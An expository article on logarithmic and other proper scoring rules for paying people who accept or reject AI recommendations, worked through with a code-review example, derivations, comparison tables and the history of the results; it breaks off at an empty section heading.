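# Logarithmic scoring rules as a payoff for people who accept or reject AI recommendations

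## What is being paid for when a person accepts or rejects an AI recommendation?

A scoring rule is a formula for paying someone based on the probability they stated and what then happened. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, the person receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to the event that occurred. When the rule is applied to an AI recommendation, the person states how probable it is that accepting would be right and is paid once the answer is known. The payment is meant to encourage them to state the probability they really hold.

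This exact design seems to have no founding paper. Its theory comes from weather forecasting and statistics, and most of the evidence on how people behave under such payments comes from experiments with other purposes. Similar designs are already in use. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, scored human judges of debates by the base-2 logarithm of the probability each judge gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for every extra round. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used a reward based on the same logarithms to train a verifier, a language model that rates solutions to maths and programming problems. Economists also pay people for stated probabilities in laboratory experiments, sometimes to study AI advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people how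 likely it was that a face in a photograph belonged to someone over 21, before and after showing them an AI recommendation, and paid them by a quadratic rather than a logarithmic formula.

### A patch, a reviewer and a recorded outcome

Suppose an AI coding assistant recommends that a software team merge a patch (a set of changes to a program). After reading the patch and the recommendation, a reviewer believes with probability p = 0.8 that the patch is correct. The reviewer then states a probability r, called the report, which may differ from p. Someone accepts the recommendation by merging the patch or rejects it by leaving the patch out. Later the team records the outcome Y, which is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose for now that the team learns Y even for a patch it rejected, which is a generous assumption because nobody runs code that was never merged.

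Only the reviewer knows p. The team can see the report, the act and the outcome, so any payment has to depend on those.

The reviewer's expected payoff is p times the payment if the recommendation was right, plus (1 − p) times the payment if it was wrong, where p is the reviewer's own probability that it was right. We assume that the reviewer wants to maximise this payoff and has no other stake in the patch. Both assumptions can fail for real reviewers, but there is little reason to use a payment that fails even for this idealised one.

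### Paying for the act

The simplest scheme pays for a good decision, regardless of the report. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an imagined experiment in which participants predict, with an AI's help, whether a defendant will be re-arrested, and earn $0.50 for every correct final decision. For the patch, the same scheme pays $0.50 for merging a correct patch or rejecting a faulty one. At p = 0.8, accepting has an expected payoff of $0.40 and rejecting has one of $0.10, so the reviewer accepts, as would any reviewer with a belief above one half.

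That cut-off is the acceptance threshold, t, and it depends on the payoffs. Suppose merging a correct patch earns 1, merging a faulty one loses 9, and rejecting earns nothing. The expected payoff from accepting is now p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.9. The same reviewer, still with a belief of 0.8, expects to lose 1 by accepting and therefore rejects. In general, if merging a correct patch earns b and merging a faulty one loses c, the threshold is c/(b + c).

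Whether the reviewer accepts or rejects, the team learns only which side of the threshold t the reviewer's belief lies on. If t is one half, a reviewer with a belief of 0.51 and one with a belief of 0.99 produce identical records. Similarly, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the usual reward for training language models to reason as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how sure the model was.

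Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an action's meaning depends on the range of beliefs for which it is the best action under the payment in force. Anyone who interprets the action assuming a different payment will misread it. A manager who sees the rejection at t = 0.9 might conclude that the reviewer thought the patch was probably faulty, when the reviewer thought it was probably sound. Researchers can easily make the same mistake. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants a well-defined decision problem in at least one condition. When the scoring is unclear, participants have to guess at their goals, and different participants may well use different thresholds.

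The lost information may not matter if the team knows its stakes and only wants this patch handled well, since a yes or no is all it needs. It matters more when the stakes change after the review, or when the team wants to know why its reviewers make mistakes. Guo and colleagues argue that the customary measure of good reliance on AI (accept when the AI is right, reject when it is wrong) fails to distinguish two problems. A person may have a poor estimate of the AI's chance of being right, or a sound estimate and a poor rule for acting on it. These problems have different remedies, and a list of accepts and rejects is not enough to tell them apart without further assumptions.

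In the face experiment, the AI recommendation moved people's stated probabilities toward it by 0.070 on average. With a threshold of one half, a shift of that size changes the decision only for someone who was already close to the threshold. Kovach and colleagues also found that people barely changed their probabilities when the recommendation confirmed a belief already near 0 or 1, and changed them more when it contradicted such a belief. Most of this pattern would not have been visible from accept-or-reject decisions alone.

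### Letting a random draw choose the act

A plain yes or no doesn't record the 0.8, so the team might let the reviewer accept by degrees. The reviewer states an acceptance probability r, and a random draw merges the patch with that probability. The team still pays for the resulting act, with 1 for merging a correct patch or rejecting a faulty one and 0 otherwise.

A reviewer who is 80 percent sure might think it natural to ask for an 80 percent chance of merging. It is a poor choice. The draw merges with probability r, and a merge succeeds with probability p; the draw rejects with probability 1 − r, and a rejection succeeds with probability 1 − p. The expected payoff is therefore

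rp + (1 − r)(1 − p),

which at p = 0.8 comes to 0.2 + 0.6r. Reporting 0.8 yields 0.68, while reporting 1 yields 0.80. Every bit of probability moved from rejecting to accepting adds to the expected payoff at the same rate, so the reviewer has no reason to stop before 1. With a belief below one half the line slopes the other way and the best report is 0.

Changing the stakes does not give the reviewer a reason to prefer a report between 0 and 1. Whatever the team pays, accepting has some expected value A to the reviewer and rejecting has some expected value R, so with the draw, a report of r has expected value rA + (1 − r)R. This is linear in r, so the best report is either 0 or 1 unless the reviewer's belief is exactly at the threshold, where A equals R and every report is equally good. In that case the team cannot interpret r as the reviewer's preferred mix of accepting and rejecting, because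 the reviewer has no preference.

We also can't infer a person's belief from how often they accept. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, which is a rate over many cases. A reviewer who thinks every patch has a 0.8 probability of being correct, and faces a threshold of one half, should merge all of them. A reviewer who merges 80 of 100 patches presumably put the probability above the threshold for those 80 and below it for the other 20, and could have been nearly certain about every patch.

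### Paying for the number itself

The remaining option is to pay for the report directly and decide separately whether to merge. If r is the reviewer's reported probability that the recommendation is right, the obvious formula pays r if it was right and 1 − r if it was wrong. This looks fair because the reviewer earns the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so misplaced confidence lowers their pay.

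The expected payoff at p = 0.8 is 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), or 0.2 + 0.6r. This is the same line as for the random draw, because paying r or 1 − r gives the reviewer the average of what the draw would have paid. So the reviewer reports 1 and expects 0.80, compared with 0.68 for an honest report of 0.8.

When a reviewer's belief p is above one half, reporting 1 instead of p raises the expected payoff by (2p − 1)(1 − p). This gain is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 0.125, and is still 0.12 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.99 it is only about 0.01, because an honest report is already close to 1. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore strongest for reviewers who are fairly sure but have real doubts, and the team wanted to learn about those doubts. A reviewer at 0.55 also does best by reporting 1, so the team learns only whether a reviewer's belief is above or below one half.

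Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates the same failure with a weather forecaster who believes tomorrow has a 70 percent chance of being sunny, a 20 percent chance of being cloudy and a 10 percent chance of being rainy. If the forecaster is paid the probability they assigned to the weather that occurs, they expect 0.54 from reporting their true beliefs and 0.70 from reporting that sunshine is certain.

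People do respond to this incentive, at least in the laboratory. Palfrey and Wang (2007), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, had 48 Princeton students watch recorded rounds of a two-player game and forecast a player's next move. They paid 16 students by the linear formula, 16 by a logarithmic one and 16 by a quadratic one. The linear group often gave forecasts of 0 or 1, and its forecasts were more extreme than those of the other two groups. Its forecasts also matched the actual frequencies badly. Near-certainty was hard to justify, since in the game's equilibrium each player picks one colour 40 percent of the time and the other 60. The groups were small, and the students were forecasting human play, not judging AI advice. But the study kept the task the same and varied the payment, which is the comparison needed to test how payment affects forecasts.

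Changing the amounts in the linear formula will not fix it. A higher rate makes the line of expected payment steeper and a flat fee raises it, but neither gives it a peak in the middle. Whenever both payments change at a constant rate as r changes, the expected payment is a weighted average of two straight lines, which is also a straight line. For 0.8 to be the best report for someone who believes 0.8, at least one of the payments must be a nonlinear function of r.

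### Proper and strictly proper payments

Write S(r, Y) for the payment when the report is r and the outcome is Y. For a reviewer with belief p, the expected score is p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0). The scoring rule is proper if an honest report always does at least as well as any other, that is, if

p·S(p, 1) + (1 − p)·S(p, 0) ≥ p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0)

for every belief p and every report r. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when r = p, so that honesty is the single best report. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of this condition to John McCarthy in 1956, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

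Under a proper scoring rule, a reviewer cannot expect to gain by lying; under a strictly proper rule, the reviewer expects to lose by it. A flat fee of $10, whatever the report and outcome, is proper but not strictly proper, because lying makes no difference to the payment. Paying for the decision has a milder version of this weakness. Suppose the team takes the report, makes whichever decision is best for someone with that belief, and pays for the decision. Hullman and colleagues show that this construction always yields a proper rule, and that for a yes-or-no decision every report on the same side of the threshold receives the same score. With the threshold t at one half, a reviewer who believes 0.8 loses nothing by reporting 0.6. The linear formula is not even proper, because this reviewer would expect to earn more by reporting 1 than by reporting 0.8.

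Papers differ in their terms and in the sign of the score. Neyman writes "proper" for what most authors call "strictly proper", and "weakly proper" for the looser condition. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) treats the score as a reward, so higher is better, while most of the recent literature treats it as a penalty to minimise.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes a scoring rule as a menu of bets. Reporting r means choosing a bet that pays S(r, 1) if the recommendation was right and S(r, 0) if it was wrong. Accept-or-reject is a menu with two bets. The linear formula offers a continuous range of bets, but the best choice is always at one end of the range, unless p is exactly one half, when all the bets are worth the same. A strictly proper rule sets the payoffs so that each belief has a different best bet, and the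 choice therefore reveals the belief. The log score is a rule of this kind, paying ln r if the recommendation was right and ln(1 − r) if it was wrong.

### A truthful report can still be wrong

A report is "truthful" here if it matches the reviewer's belief. Under Gneiting and Raftery's definition of strict propriety, forecasters earn the highest expected score by reporting their own "best judgement", which need not be any good. A reviewer who believes a patch has a 0.8 probability of being correct and reports 0.8 is truthful even if the patch is faulty. The report is also truthful if only half of the patches this reviewer rates at 0.8 are correct, although the reviewer is then poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies over many cases. Someone who skims the patch, has no idea whether it is correct and says 0.5 is also truthful.

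Mistaken beliefs cost reviewers money under a strictly proper rule. Neyman points out that the expected loss is the same whether a reviewer believes 0.8 but reports 0.95, or sincerely believes and reports 0.95 when the patch's chance of being correct, given the evidence, is 0.8. The reviewer who misreports can foresee the loss and avoid it by telling the truth, but the one who is mistaken expects no loss and will find out only from a run of disappointing scores, if at all.

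Overstating a belief and sincerely holding an overconfident one look alike from outside. The debate judges whom Michael and colleagues scored by the logarithmic rule were fairly well calibrated overall, but overconfident when they were most sure. We can't tell from their scores alone whether they overstated their beliefs or reported them honestly.

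## Why does a logarithmic payoff make the truthful report the best one?

Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the best possible log score is 0, which a person gets by giving probability 1 to what happened. A report of 0.8 scores ln 0.8, or −0.223, if the patch was correct and ln 0.2, or −1.609, if it was faulty.

The linear formula failed because each equal step toward certainty changed the score by the same amount. With logarithms, each further step adds less to the score if the reviewer is right and subtracts more if the reviewer is wrong. Raising the report from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.118 if the patch is correct and subtracts 0.693 if it is faulty. A reviewer with a belief of 0.8 would therefore expect to gain 0.8 × 0.118, or 0.094, and lose 0.2 × 0.693, or 0.139, so the reviewer keeps the report at 0.8.

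### The peak of the expected score

For a reviewer with belief p, the expected score from reporting r is

E(r) = p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of ln r is 1/r, and the slope of ln(1 − r) is −1/(1 − r), so the derivative is

E′(r) = p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r)/(r(1 − r)).

The denominator is positive for any report strictly between 0 and 1, so the expected score rises while r is below p, falls once r is above p, and is highest at r = p. The second derivative, −p/r² − (1 − p)/(1 − r)², is negative everywhere, which confirms that the curve has a single peak. If a reviewer is certain the patch is correct, p = 1 and the expected score is ln r, which is highest at r = 1, so the truthful report is still the best one.

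The logarithm's slope is 1/r, so a small increase in the report r raises the payment for a correct patch at that rate. The reviewer believes the patch is correct with probability p, so the expected gain accrues at the rate p/r, which equals 1 when r = p. The expected loss from a lower payment for an incorrect patch also accrues at a rate of 1 there, so the two cancel at the honest report. The figures below are for a reviewer who believes the patch is correct with probability 0.8.

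| Report r | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score | Expected loss from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.70 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.526 | 0.026 |
| 0.80 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.545 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.929 | 0.429 |

Gross exaggeration lowers the expected score a lot, but small misreports barely change it because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. Someone who believes 0.80 but reports 0.81 lowers their expected score by about 0.0003, which is three hundredths of a cent if the team pays a dollar per unit of score.

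### The cost of a false report

The last column of the table has a general formula. Subtracting the expected score of a report r from that of the honest report p gives

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is not symmetric. A reviewer who believes 0.8 and reports 0.9 expects to lose 0.044, while one who believes 0.9 and reports 0.8 expects to lose 0.037.

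The divergence also gives a second proof of truthfulness, without calculus on the expected score. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to the ratios r/p and (1 − r)/(1 − p) shows that the expected gain from misreporting is at most

p(r/p − 1) + (1 − p)((1 − r)/(1 − p) − 1) = (r − p) + (p − r) = 0,

and it equals 0 only if r = p. So no false report can match the honest one.

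An honest reviewer with belief p has an expected score of p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is minus the Shannon entropy of the belief, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is −0.693 at a belief of 0.5, −0.500 at 0.8 and −0.056 at 0.99. Honest reviewers should therefore expect worse scores on hard patches than on easy ones. If a team compares raw scores from different patches, the differences will partly reflect how hard the patches were.

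McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, explains the connection with entropy by counting information. If a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of one quarter and it rains, that probability has to double twice to reach certainty, so the forecaster learns two bits of information. A forecaster who had said one half learns only one bit. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, the log score is the number of bits the forecaster learns from the outcome. McCutcheon writes that "the less he learns tomorrow, the more he knows today", so a good forecaster has little left to learn.

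### What the AI's message is worth to the reviewer

The same quantities put a value on the AI's message. Suppose the reviewer has read the patch but not the assistant's verdict, and believes with probability 0.6 that the patch is correct. The assistant will send either "merge" or "not sure". The reviewer expects "merge" with probability two thirds and would then believe 0.8; after "not sure" the reviewer would believe 0.2. (These beliefs average 0.6, as they must if the reviewer is consistent.)

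Without the message, the best expected score is −0.673. With it, the best expected score is −0.500 whichever message arrives, since beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 are equally uncertain. The reviewer therefore expects to gain 0.173 from hearing the assistant. In general the gain is the entropy of the outcome before the message minus the average entropy after it:

H(Y) − H(Y | message) = I(Y; message).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the message and the outcome. It is also the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the earlier belief to the later one, so it is never negative.

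A particular message can still lower a reviewer's expected payoff. If hearing "not sure" moves the reviewer's belief from 0.9 to 0.6, the expected payoff from a truthful report falls from −0.325 to −0.673. But reporting 0.9 while believing 0.6 has an expected payoff of −0.984, so the reviewer is better off having heard the message.

This assumes the reviewer reads the message correctly. Suppose the assistant answers "merge" to everything, so the answer carries no information and the chance of a correct patch stays at 0.6. A reviewer who moves to 0.8 anyway scores 0.105 worse on average than one who ignores the message.

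Mutual information measures a message's value to someone paid by log score, but the same message may have a different value to someone else. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Reporting for a log score and deciding whether to merge are two different decision problems. With an acceptance threshold of 0.9, the team rejects the patch at a probability of 0.6, 0.8 or 0.2, so a message worth 0.173 to the reviewer has no value for the merge decision.

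### Rescaling the payment

A payment equal to the log score is never positive, so a team will probably want to add a fixed fee and choose a scale. Neither changes the best report. If the payment is a + b times the score, with b positive, the expected payment is a + b·E(r), which peaks at the same r as E(r). Changing the base of the logarithm also just rescales the score, so the base-2 scores that Michael and colleagues gave their debate judges create the same incentive as natural logarithms.

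The fee may even depend on the outcome. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) notes that two rules have the same divergence if they differ only by an amount that depends on the outcome, so a given misreport lowers the expected payoff equally under both. The team could add $5 whenever a patch proves correct without distorting the reports, as long as the reviewer can't affect whether it is correct. But using a different multiplier for each outcome does distort them. If the team pays 2 ln r for correct patches and ln(1 − r) for faulty ones, a reviewer who believes the probability that a patch is correct is 0.8 does best by reporting 0.89.

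The scale b affects how much work the reviewer puts in, because multiplying the score by b multiplies the gain from any piece of information by b. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives this for a prediction market that pays traders by the logarithmic rule and concludes that b is the price the market pays for information. If checking the assistant's verdict takes a dollar's worth of effort and yields 0.173 units of information, the check is worthwhile when b is $10 per unit, because it earns $1.73, but not when b is $5, because it earns 86 cents.

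In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, John McCarthy (1981) recalled that in his 1956 paper he considered how to pay a weatherman who could run experiments at some cost. He wanted the weatherman to report honestly and to run exactly the experiments the employer would have chosen. His solution amounted to selling the weatherman the business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. A log score with a fixed b achieves honest reporting but not, in general, the employer's choice of experiments, because it rewards information at the same rate whether or not the employer has any use for it.

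### Adding up scores over many patches

Suppose the reviewer reports 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 for three patches, and the first and third prove correct while the second proves faulty. The log scores are −0.223, −0.916 and −0.105, which sum to −1.245. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so this total is the logarithm of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288. If the patches are independent, 0.288 is the probability of all three outcomes according to the reviewer's reports. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood of the reports, and its logarithm the log-likelihood.

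A colleague who said 0.5 each time gave the same record a probability of 0.125. The ratio of the two likelihoods is about 2.3, and the difference between the two total scores is the logarithm of that ratio. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two sets of probabilities equally likely to be right should now favour the first by about 2.3 to 1. Three patches are too few to establish much, but the scores add up in the same way over three hundred.

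The outcomes don't need to be independent if the reviewer learns each one before making the next report. Each report is then conditional on the earlier outcomes, and the product is still the probability of the whole record.

The statistician Robert Winkler distinguished two uses for a payoff based on stated probabilities, to encourage honest reports and to evaluate the assessor, and showed that only a logarithmic payoff serves both. This result depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If the evaluator wants to compare reviewers by likelihood, adding up each reviewer's log scores gives the log-likelihood to compare. Forecasting tournaments have less formal aims, and their scoring rules differ. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Metaculus uses logarithmic scores while Good Judgment Open uses Brier scores.

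### More than two outcomes

Suppose a team records whether the patch works, does nothing, or breaks something else. The reviewer states three probabilities that sum to 1 and receives the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. The truthful report is still best, because the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 again limits the expected gain from misreporting. That gain is at most the sum of the reported probabilities minus the sum of the believed ones, which is 1 − 1 = 0.

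If the reviewer reports 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the patch works, the score is ln 0.8, and it would be the same however the reviewer had split the remaining 0.2. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) defines this property, called locality, as the score depending only on the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. The three-outcome Brier score is not local because it subtracts the squared error on every outcome. When the patch works, the Brier score is −0.06 for a report of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 but −0.08 for 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

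With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only smooth, strictly proper rule that is local, apart from the rescalings above. McCutcheon credits this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and gives a short argument for it. Let f(q) be the payment when the reviewer gave probability q to what happened. A reviewer with beliefs p₁, p₂ and p₃ considers moving a little reported probability from the second outcome to the first. The expected gain is p₁f′(p₁) per unit moved, and the expected loss is p₂f′(p₂). If the truthful report is best, these must be equal, since otherwise a small move in one direction or the other would raise the expected payment.

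With three outcomes, p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers that sum to less than 1, so p·f′(p) must be the same for every p. (Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 can't appear in the same forecast, but each can appear with 0.05, so p·f′(p) has the same value at 0.8 and 0.9 as it has at 0.05.) If we call this value a, then f′(p) = a/p, so f(p) must be a ln p + b for some constant b.

With two outcomes the argument fails, because the second probability is always 1 − p. Making the truthful report the best one then requires only that p·f′(p) equal (1 − p)·f′(1 − p), and many functions satisfy that. Aczel and Ostrowski, in *On the Characterization of Shannon's Entropy by Shannon's Inequality*, give the counterexample f(p) = 2p − p², for which p·f′(p) is 2p(1 − p), which has the same value at p and 1 − p. This function is the two-outcome Brier score plus 1. Used unchanged for three outcomes, it can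 reward a false report more than a truthful one. A reviewer with beliefs of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 expects a score of 0.806 from reporting them truthfully and 0.812 from reporting about 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06.

Every scoring rule is local when a recommendation is either right or wrong, so locality is no reason to prefer the log score in that case. It becomes relevant once the team records three or more outcomes, but even then the theorem doesn't establish that a score should be local. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* makes this point before arguing for locality on other grounds.

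McCutcheon's case for it uses an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy thinks the die, if rolled, has a one in three chance of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks one in two. If the coin lands heads, the die isn't rolled, but Amy still gets a worse Brier score than Beatrice because they gave different probabilities for the six.

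The philosopher James Joyce once argued that if two different forecasts score equally well on an outcome, their midpoint should score strictly better, because a random move away from the midpoint is as likely to lead away from the truth as toward it. The log score violates this condition here. McCutcheon replies that shifting probability between two outcomes that didn't happen moves the forecast neither toward the truth nor away from it. I find no comparable answer to Amy's complaint in Joyce's condition, which he later treated as optional.

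### Where the result came from

Good's 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, which proposed the log score, was based on a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. Good mentioned a connection with information theory, which Claude Shannon had founded a few years earlier.

McCarthy announced in his 1956 paper, *Measures of the Value of Information*, that the logarithm was the only payment of its kind. According to Aczel and Ostrowski, he credited the theorem to the mathematician Andrew Gleason but gave no proof and omitted the condition that there be more than two outcomes. Gleason noticed the error. McCarthy admitted in a 1981 letter that he had "lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue". Gleason, Fischer and Rényi each later proved the theorem without assuming that the payment function is smooth, and Aczel and Ostrowski published shortened versions of Rényi's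 proof after his death.

Leonard Savage's 1971 article placed the log score in a much larger family of scoring rules. Its central theorem, as Neyman sets it out, is that under every strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of their belief, and that every such function yields a strictly proper rule. For the log score, the function is minus the entropy. Sono (2006), in a Japanese study of the article's final section, traces it to at least ten years of Savage's discussions with Bruno de Finetti.

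Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's work to measure how much an experiment teaches when the aim is knowledge rather than a decision. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, observed that scientists seldom know what their results will be worth, and that they would choose the most informative experiment if their utility came from reporting their beliefs under a suitable scoring rule. Adding the condition of locality makes that rule logarithmic, and later papers such as *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) usually cite Bernardo for this uniqueness theorem.

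### What the proof assumes

The proof holds for any belief p, well founded or not, but it does need the following:

- The reviewer has a single probability for the patch being correct, and understands how the payment depends on the report.
- The reviewer maximises the expected score. Someone who dislikes financial risk may prefer a safer report when the score is paid in money.
- The reviewer gains or loses nothing else from the report, or from the decision to merge.
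- The report affects neither whether the patch is correct nor whether the team finds out.
- The outcome the team records is the one it meant to ask about. A patch that passes its tests may still be faulty, and the reviewer will report the probability of whatever the team scores.
- The team pays the score in full, however low it is. If it refuses to go below −2, the reviewer who believes 0.8 expects −0.4 from reporting 1 and −0.5 from telling the truth.
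- The payment is the reviewer's own score. A prize for the highest score in the team would reward lucky exaggeration.

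## How does the logarithmic payoff compare with other proper scoring rules?

The log score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules. By Savage's theorem, each corresponds to a strictly convex function of the belief. The choice of function determines how much each false report lowers the reviewer's expected payoff, and the common rules differ most in their payoffs for a reviewer who is nearly certain.

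### Building a rule from a curve

Let G be a strictly convex function on the interval from 0 to 1, so that its graph lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact. When the reviewer reports r, the team draws the tangent to the graph at r. It pays the tangent's height at 1 if the recommendation was right, and the tangent's height at 0 if it was wrong:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

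S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

A reviewer with belief p weights these payments by p and 1 − p, and the weighted average is the tangent's height at p, or G(r) + (p − r)G′(r). No tangent rises above the graph, so the most the reviewer can expect is G(p), and only the tangent at p reaches it. Reporting r instead costs

G(p) − G(r) − (p − r)G′(r),

which is the vertical gap at p between the graph and the tangent at r. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the log score it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

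For example, let G(p) = −p(1 − p). At 0.9 the graph has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so the tangent there has height −0.01 at 1 and −0.81 at 0. These heights are the Brier scores for a report of 0.9. At 0.8 the tangent's height is −0.17 and the graph's is −0.16, so a reviewer who believes 0.8 expects to score 0.01 less by reporting 0.9 than by reporting 0.8.

| Rule | Score if right | Score if wrong | G(p) | Curvature G″(p) |
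|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | ln r | ln(1 − r) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 1/(p(1 − p)) |
| Brier | −(1 − r)² | −r² | −p(1 − p) | 2 |
| Spherical | r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) | (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) |

The spherical rule treats the pair (r, 1 − r) as a point in the plane and divides it by its distance from the origin, which puts it on a circle of radius 1. The score is the coordinate for the actual outcome, so it lies between 0 and 1.

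The negative of G measures the reviewer's uncertainty. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) uses such measures to choose the next survey question. It pairs the log score with Shannon entropy and the Brier score with Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is proportional to p(1 − p).

### The price of overconfidence

The curvature G″ measures how sharply the graph of G bends away from its tangent, and a small misreport of size d lowers the expected score by about ½G″(p)d² at belief p. Under the Brier score, this loss is d² at every belief. Under the log score, the curvature is 4 at a belief of 0.5, 6.25 at 0.8 and 101 at 0.99. The spherical rule's curvature falls as the belief approaches 0 or 1, from 2.83 at 0.5 to 1.03 at 0.99.

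| Belief and report | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.8, reports 0.9 | 0.0444 | 0.0100 | 0.0074 |
| Believes 0.99, reports 0.999 | 0.0141 | 0.000081 | 0.000041 |

The team can multiply any rule by a constant, so comparing 0.0444 with 0.01 means little by itself. The ratio between the losses from the two misreports under the same rule doesn't depend on that constant. Under the log score, exaggerating from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the expected payoff about a third as much as exaggerating from 0.8 to 0.9. The ratio is only 1/123 under the Brier score and 1/181 under the spherical rule. If the team scaled up the Brier score until exaggerating from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the expected payoff by 0.0444, exaggerating from 0.99 to 0.999 would still lower it by only 0.00036, about a fortieth of the reduction under the log score.

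Exaggerating a report of 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by less than one percentage point, but it cuts the stated chance of a fault from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Someone planning repairs for 10,000 merged patches would then expect 10 faults instead of 100. The Brier score depends on the difference between the probabilities, while the log score depends on their ratios. Neyman therefore recommends the log score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

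### Every proper rule is a mixture of accept-or-reject decisions

The curvature can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. If the stakes are scaled so that rejecting a correct patch brings a loss of 1 − t and merging a faulty one brings a loss of t, the acceptance threshold is t.

We can score a report r by the decision it would lead to at that threshold. The loss is 1 − t if the patch was correct and r was below t, t if the patch was faulty and r was at or above t, and zero otherwise. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that computing this loss requires only the outcome and whether r reached t.

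The report's score is the sum of these losses over all thresholds, with threshold t given weight w(t). If the patch was correct, the report incurs a loss at every threshold above r, so the total is the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from r to 1. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), this is the integral of 1/t, which equals −ln r. If the patch was faulty, the report incurs a loss at every threshold up to r, and the total is the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to r, which equals −ln(1 − r) with the same weight. These are the log scores with the sign reversed. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − r)² and r², the Brier losses.

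In general, the weight at threshold t is the curvature G″(t). Raising a report from just below t to just above it changes only the decision at that threshold, from rejecting to merging. As the report passes t, the score rises at the rate (1 − t)G″(t) if the patch was correct and falls at the rate tG″(t) if it was faulty.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the integral to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, and its interpretation as a collection of decision problems to Mark Schervish in 1989. David Hand later rediscovered proper rules in this form, according to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025). *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) formally states the theorem. Its conditions exclude losses that jump to infinity at the endpoints but allow the log loss, which grows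 to infinity gradually.

A rule with all its weight on one threshold is an ordinary accept-or-reject payment, as *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) notes. It is proper but not strictly proper. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a rule is strictly proper if it puts positive weight on almost every threshold.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, puts all the weight on a decision threshold of one half. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, with a share above 50 percent, while the Brier score stayed below 15 percent and the log score below 5 percent. A single threshold can hide large differences between forecasts. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its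 world*, consider two sources that give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 for the same claim. Averaging them gives 0.55 and multiplying their odds gives 0.63. Both results lead to the same decision at a threshold of one half, but to different decisions at 0.6.

The log score gives equal weight to equal steps in the log-odds of the threshold t, ln(t/(1 − t)). Thresholds between 0.99 and 0.999 have a total weight of 2.31, slightly more than the 2.20 for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, the totals for these two ranges are 0.018 and 0.8.

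### When the AI is almost always right, or almost always wrong

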